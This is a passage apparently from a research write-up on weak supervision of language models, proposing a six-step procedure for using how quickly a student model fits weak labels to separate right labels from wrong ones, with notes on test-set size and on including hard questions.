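Asking the student first therefore provides most of the information one might hope to get from fitting speed. Speed could still help with hidden facts, because training on related questions may help the student fit a right label but not a wrong one. If so, among questions where the student had no settled answer, the labels it fits early should be right more often than those it fits late.

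### A procedure for weak labels

Researchers could test that prediction, and use speed where it proves informative, as follows:

1. **Check a random sample of the weak labels against trusted sources.** Leave the weak labels in the training set, errors included, and record separately which are right. These audit examples show how fast the student fits the supervisor's real errors, which random errors can't. Keep a second set of questions with trusted answers out of training altogether.
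2. **Question the student before training.** Use several prompts with solved examples, and record the probability of the weak label and of the strongest competing answer. Sort the labels into those the student agrees with, those it confidently contradicts and those on which it has no settled answer.
3. **Fine-tune at a low learning rate and log the losses.** Score only the answer tokens, and check all the examples at the same points, several times within the first epoch.
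4. **Compare labels of the same question type and the same group from step 2.** Set each cut-off on half of the audit examples and test it on the other half. If speed doesn't separate them within a group, ignore it for that group.
5. **Track two numbers on the held-out questions.** One is accuracy against the trusted answers. The other is how often the student repeats the supervisor's answer where the supervisor is wrong. If the second rises while the first falls, the student is learning to imitate errors, and the researchers should stop.
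6. **Retrain the original student on the labels that pass.** Compare it with students trained on all the labels with early stopping, and on labels chosen only by the questioning in step 2. Use trusted questions that played no part in the earlier choices.

The last comparison shows whether recording speed was worth the effort, but it needs a fairly large test set. At 75 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 200 questions and 1 point with 2,000, so a useful gain could easily go unnoticed with a small set.

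The trusted answers must also cover hard questions. People can check labels most easily on easy questions, where the student is likely to know the answer and the supervisor is likely to be right. A cut-off chosen using only easy questions may fail on those for which nobody has a reliable answer, where weak supervision matters most.
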